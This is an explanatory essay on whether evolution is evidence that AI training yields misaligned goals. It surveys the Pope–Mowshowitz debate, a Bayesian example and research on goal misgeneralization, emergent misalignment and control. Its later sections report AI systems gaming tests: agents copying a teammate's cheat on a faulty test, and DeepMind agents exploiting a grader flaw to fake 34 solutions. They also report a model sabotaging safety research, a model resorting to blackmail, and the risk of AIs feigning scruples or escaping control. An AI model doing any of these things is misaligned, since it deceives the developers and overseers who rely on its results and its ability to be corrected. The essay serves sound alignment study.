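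The missing ruins are informative only if other species reached that stage. If ten did, each with an even chance of dying out, the chance of finding no failures would be about one in a thousand, but if none did, it would be 100 percent, however dangerous intelligence is. An earlier species that survived would also have left little room for humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people drove the other human species to extinction and became the dominant tool-user. Humans could therefore expect to find failed predecessors or none at all, but hardly ever successful ones. Finding none mostly suggests that species rarely reach that stage.

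Shulman and Bostrom partly avoid the selection effect by looking outside the human line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Human existence did not require octopuses, crows or elephants to become intelligent, so their intelligence is evidence that such abilities are not extremely hard to evolve, although an unknown lucky trait in the common ancestor could have helped all of these lineages. No similar evidence exists for values, because no other species has learned what natural selection is and then chosen what to do about it.

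The selection effect weakens Cannell's observation more than Yudkowsky's. Anyone who can ask the question must belong to a species that has not died out, so humanity's survival was certain to be part of the evidence. But a species obsessed with descendants could have asked the same question, so the use of contraception was not certain to be part of it. If anything, humans are probably a milder case of departure from fitness than average, because species that departed much further have died out.

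Self-indication favours worlds in which intelligent species are common, which might seem to help Cannell. But humans have seen no sign of alien civilizations, and Shulman and Bostrom note that self-indication at first favours explanations in which many species become intelligent but don't spread through space, perhaps because nearly all of them destroy themselves.

### Landmines for hubcaps

Pope would set evolution aside even if none of these problems existed. In a parable from *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, engineers are trying to build strong, reliable cars. Someone warns that the cars may explode, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers discover that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and use armed landmines as hubcaps. Pope concludes that other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this. The example could even mislead them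 into putting armour between the driver and the wheels when the real danger is a fire in the fuel tank.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons. He argues that past cases nearly always involve some mechanism that people understand and does not apply directly to the present. He also considers the clown example informative, because if a company that used landmines as hubcaps had come to dominate the car market, people would have reason to trust car companies less.

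Mowshowitz also asks readers to imagine that civilization had taken millions of years to develop, with steady gains in ability, and that people consciously put their genetic fitness first. He thinks it would be crazy for someone in that world to have the same expectations about AI as someone in ours. If he is right, what actually happened must be evidence about AI.

Pope answers that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other. For instance, the dust on his pillow has no bearing on North Korea's nuclear weapons. He accepts that evolution and AI development share some causes but says that these have different effects in each. For example, a more powerful learning process that runs for longer makes more progress. This principle gives reason to expect steady improvement from larger AI training runs, but it produced a sudden jump in human evolution because culture preserved a great deal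 of learning that death had previously erased. On this account, someone with a reassuring view of AI would have expected the jump.

The parable makes this look easier than it is, because its readers know exactly why the cars exploded, whereas Kulveit and others dispute why human abilities grew so fast. Mowshowitz is right that a difference between two cases is not enough to dismiss a comparison, since every war and financial crisis differs from the last. But historians can compare crises because they can name causes that recur, such as excessive debt. Someone who uses evolution as a warning must likewise name the cause it shares with AI training.

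### The same evidence and two conclusions

Much of this dispute depends on one probability. Let T be the claim that capable minds tend not to want what their training selected for, in AI training as well as in evolution. Let H be the observation that humans do not want fitness above all. Two people, Ann and Ben, both start out thinking that T has a 50 percent chance of being true, and both think that H had a 90 percent chance of happening if T is true. Ann gives H a 60 percent chance if T is false. By Bayes' theorem, her new probability for T is

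P(T | H) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

Ben thinks the peculiarities of evolution would have led to H even if T were false, so he gives H a 90 percent chance in that case.

| | Chance of H if T is true | Chance of H if T is false | Belief in T, given H | Belief in T, if people had put fitness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Ben | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

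Ann and Ben agree about humans and disagree only about how people would probably have turned out if AI training had no such tendency. Pope describes his disagreement with Soares about the jump in capability the same way. He says Soares thinks the jump almost certainly would not have happened without some general cause that also applies to AI, while Pope thinks it almost certainly would have happened anyway.

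The last column is Mowshowitz's test. Anyone who would believe T less in the world he imagines has to believe it more in ours, but perhaps only slightly more. Pope considers that world close to impossible. Suppose it had a 1 percent chance of being real, and living in it would lower someone's belief in T from 50 to 10 percent. Living in our world should then raise that belief only to 50.4 percent.

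Several facts about evolution support Ben. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, genes have no obvious way to attach a motive to a learned concept, and animals have too few offspring to learn from. Each fact makes H likely even if AI training works well, and each applies to AI weakly or not at all. So Ann's 60 percent is probably too low, and the case should change people's views less than it changes hers. To go from 50 to 95 percent confidence in T on this evidence alone, a person would have to believe that H had only about a 5 percent chance of happening if T is false.

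### Whether evidence from AI has replaced the analogy

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* holds that the analogy might have been reasonable in 2005 but that direct evidence has since superseded it. Similarly, the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people is a sensible starting point for forecasting the next war. It would be absurd to estimate casualties in the war in Ukraine from this fact, because even poor reports from that war are better evidence.

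This argument is persuasive about existing AI models, which researchers can test directly. An AI that could overpower humanity does not exist yet, so researchers have to predict its behavior from other cases. Evidence from today's models is more useful for this than evidence from apes, since future systems will probably be developed from today's models, but researchers still have to extrapolate from it. The findings so far are mixed.

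An early result came from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before and often ignoring the coin. This closely resembles the human taste for sugar, since the agents kept pursuing something that had accompanied success in training, even when it no longer did. But the agents were small networks with no understanding of what anyone wanted from them, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

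In experiments on language models, by contrast, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour has led to others. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated situations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on programming tasks could have similar effects, including sabotage of safety research. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) cite the possible explanation that narrow training brings out a harmful persona, which then shapes behaviour in many areas. The spread is uneven, however. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

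Training rewarded a bad habit in these models, and they learned a broader version of it. This is different from pursuing a proxy as people pursue sweetness. If narrow training can spread bad behaviour, it might also spread good behaviour.

### Good behaviour that spread

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this possibility. They replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded fifteen traits, including honesty, caution and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data only. The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers or teams had built independently, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and it was significantly worse on three.

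In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large gain that still leaves a lot of cheating. These results count against the idea that training produces only narrow habits that happen to earn reward. They do not show what such a model would do with a real opportunity to take control.

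The type of training matters. Anthropic found that training on situations close to its tests lowered the rate of misbehaviour on those tests but did not improve results on separate audits. The tests had become a poor proxy, because a developer who looked only at them would think the model had improved more than it had. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, did improve behaviour on tests that looked nothing like the training material. Teaching a model to explain why some actions are better than others was more effective than only showing it good actions.

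In another experiment, Anthropic taught each model one of two written specifications of its values, then trained all the models on the same preferences about cheese. The models went on to form different preferences about subjects such as art and transport, each in line with the specification it had learned. This illustrates Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training alone cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. Developers can also use such specifications to influence which goal a model learns, whereas natural selection had no way to attach an explanation to the human taste for sugar.

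### Wanting the score itself

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for MIRI (Rogero 2026), describes most of the measures used in training as proxies, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and automatic tests for working code. It finds that more capable models exploit the gaps between proxy and goal in more sophisticated ways. These proxies are in the developers' scoring system, whereas in the evolutionary case the proxy is in the animal's head.

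*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* reports various signs that AIs seek high scores, or selection by the training process, for their own sake. People know about fitness and mostly ignore it, whereas an AI of this kind would know about its selection criterion and care about it too much. It would still be misaligned, because its developers would have got exactly what they trained for rather than what they intended. A man who spent his life savings to become a sperm donor would be a better analogy for this kind of misalignment than contraception is.

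Cheating can also spread without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by breaking its instructions. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated, while 33 percent of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

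Ninety-four percent of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

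Some of the results are more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Within a single conversation, however, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not seen one.

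The agents' weights never changed, so these experiments are closer to the spread of a custom through a tribe than to training that instills goals badly. Some agents may have taken the word "accepted" as permission, and others may have copied the only code that worked. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had the same kind of flaw, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary work.

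According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Google DeepMind saw cheating spread among AI agents when nobody had planted it. The company set 100 agents to work together on 71 open problems, and after about an hour they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the method for exploiting it spread through a shared library. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34.

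### What the experiments cannot reach

People could test, correct and switch off all of these systems. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, treat alignment as the question of whether success on the requirements used in training extends to requirements the system has not encountered. They show how much independent testing is needed for strong evidence about the kinds of requirement the tests represent. Predicting when learning will extend to other kinds remains an open problem. Nobody can safely test the requirement "Do not seize power when you easily could" on a system able to seize power.

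This helps Yudkowsky and Soares's case only if systems that could seize power differ sharply from those that came just before. Kraus (2025), reviewing their book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds that they do not make clear why they expect such a sharp difference. If abilities grow gradually, each generation of AI can help make the next one safer, and good results from one generation are fair evidence about the next. Kraus does not claim to know that growth will be gradual, and thinks it is too early for either side to declare victory.

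### Can the evolutionary story be tested?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the same book more harshly. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology. They argue that a theory that predicts disaster only from future superintelligent systems, and nothing testable about earlier ones, cannot be proved wrong until it is too late to matter. When existing models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings cookies to the office could also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

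Barnett and colleagues also dispute the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares offer. The book's online supplement lists cases such as a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated at programming, and the Grok chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this behavior to "alien drives", but Barnett and colleagues consider the drives human, since Hitler was a person and people also blackmail and cheat.

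Part of the theory is open to the charge that it can't be tested, because the claim that good behaviour in weak systems will not last in strong ones makes no prediction about weak systems. But the underlying idea, that a trained mind may keep a stand-in for its goal when circumstances change, is testable. It passed one test when Langosco's agents did not go for the coin. It did less well in another, when the model that OpenAI trained on health conversations also improved in other areas.

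Barnett and colleagues' alternatives are flexible too, since people do so many terrible things that hardly any misbehaviour would count against a theory of "human drives". The cookie comparison is also imperfect, because people trust their colleagues partly from long experience of other people, and nobody has spent months adjusting a colleague's brain until the colleague seemed friendly. Barnett and colleagues are also confident that developers can fix problems step by step while AIs are still only about as hard to control as a large company like Microsoft, but that claim has not been tested in the hardest case either.

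Barnett and colleagues offer childhood as a better analogy than evolution. A person who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably come to condemn it too, so in this case "you do get what you train for". But many medieval merchants who grew up in such a culture learned the rule and also learned to get around it, by disguising interest as a charge for exchanging currencies.

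### How human-like safe motives must be

Both sides of that argument treat alien motives as the main danger. Carlsmith questions this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He accepts that AIs may well have strange motives, but doubts that such motives must lead to catastrophe.

He first gives a reason to expect less strangeness than the evolutionary story suggests. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness to care about, but language models learn about honesty and harm from human writing before developers shape their behaviour. These concepts can therefore become motives, though a model may have a concept without caring about it. In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith adds that people should learn from good cases as well as bad ones. Sydney, the erratic personality of Microsoft's Bing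 chatbot, alarmed many people in 2023. If Sydney was evidence that alignment is hard, the scarcity of similar cases since then is some evidence that it is easier.

Carlsmith mainly argues that developers should build AIs that follow instructions and turn down chances to escape control, rather than an AI that reshapes the whole future and can't be corrected. An AI with that much power would need almost exactly the right values, because extreme optimization can turn a small flaw into a disaster. The approach he prefers depends less on the outcomes an AI would like to see than on what it refuses to do, and leaves more room for error. He compares it to software that recognizes cats in photographs, which can be reliable enough for ordinary use even though specially altered pictures can fool it where they would not fool a person.

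Human beings fit this picture better than they fit the story of a failed fitness maximizer. People do not fully share one another's values, and most would resist being killed or brainwashed, yet they do not try to kill everyone else. The human case cannot show how much this is due to their motives and how much to other people's ability to stop them.

Carlsmith lists several ways his approach could fail. An AI that also had ambitions of its own might look for the nearest plan that its scruples did not forbid, much as the merchants did with interest. It might only pretend to have scruples while developers could still change it. Strange motives also make it harder to predict how an AI will act in a new situation, and its refusals would have to hold the first time it had a real chance to take over. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that they would hold, but he considers depending on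 them extremely dangerous and wants any period in which people must do so to be short.
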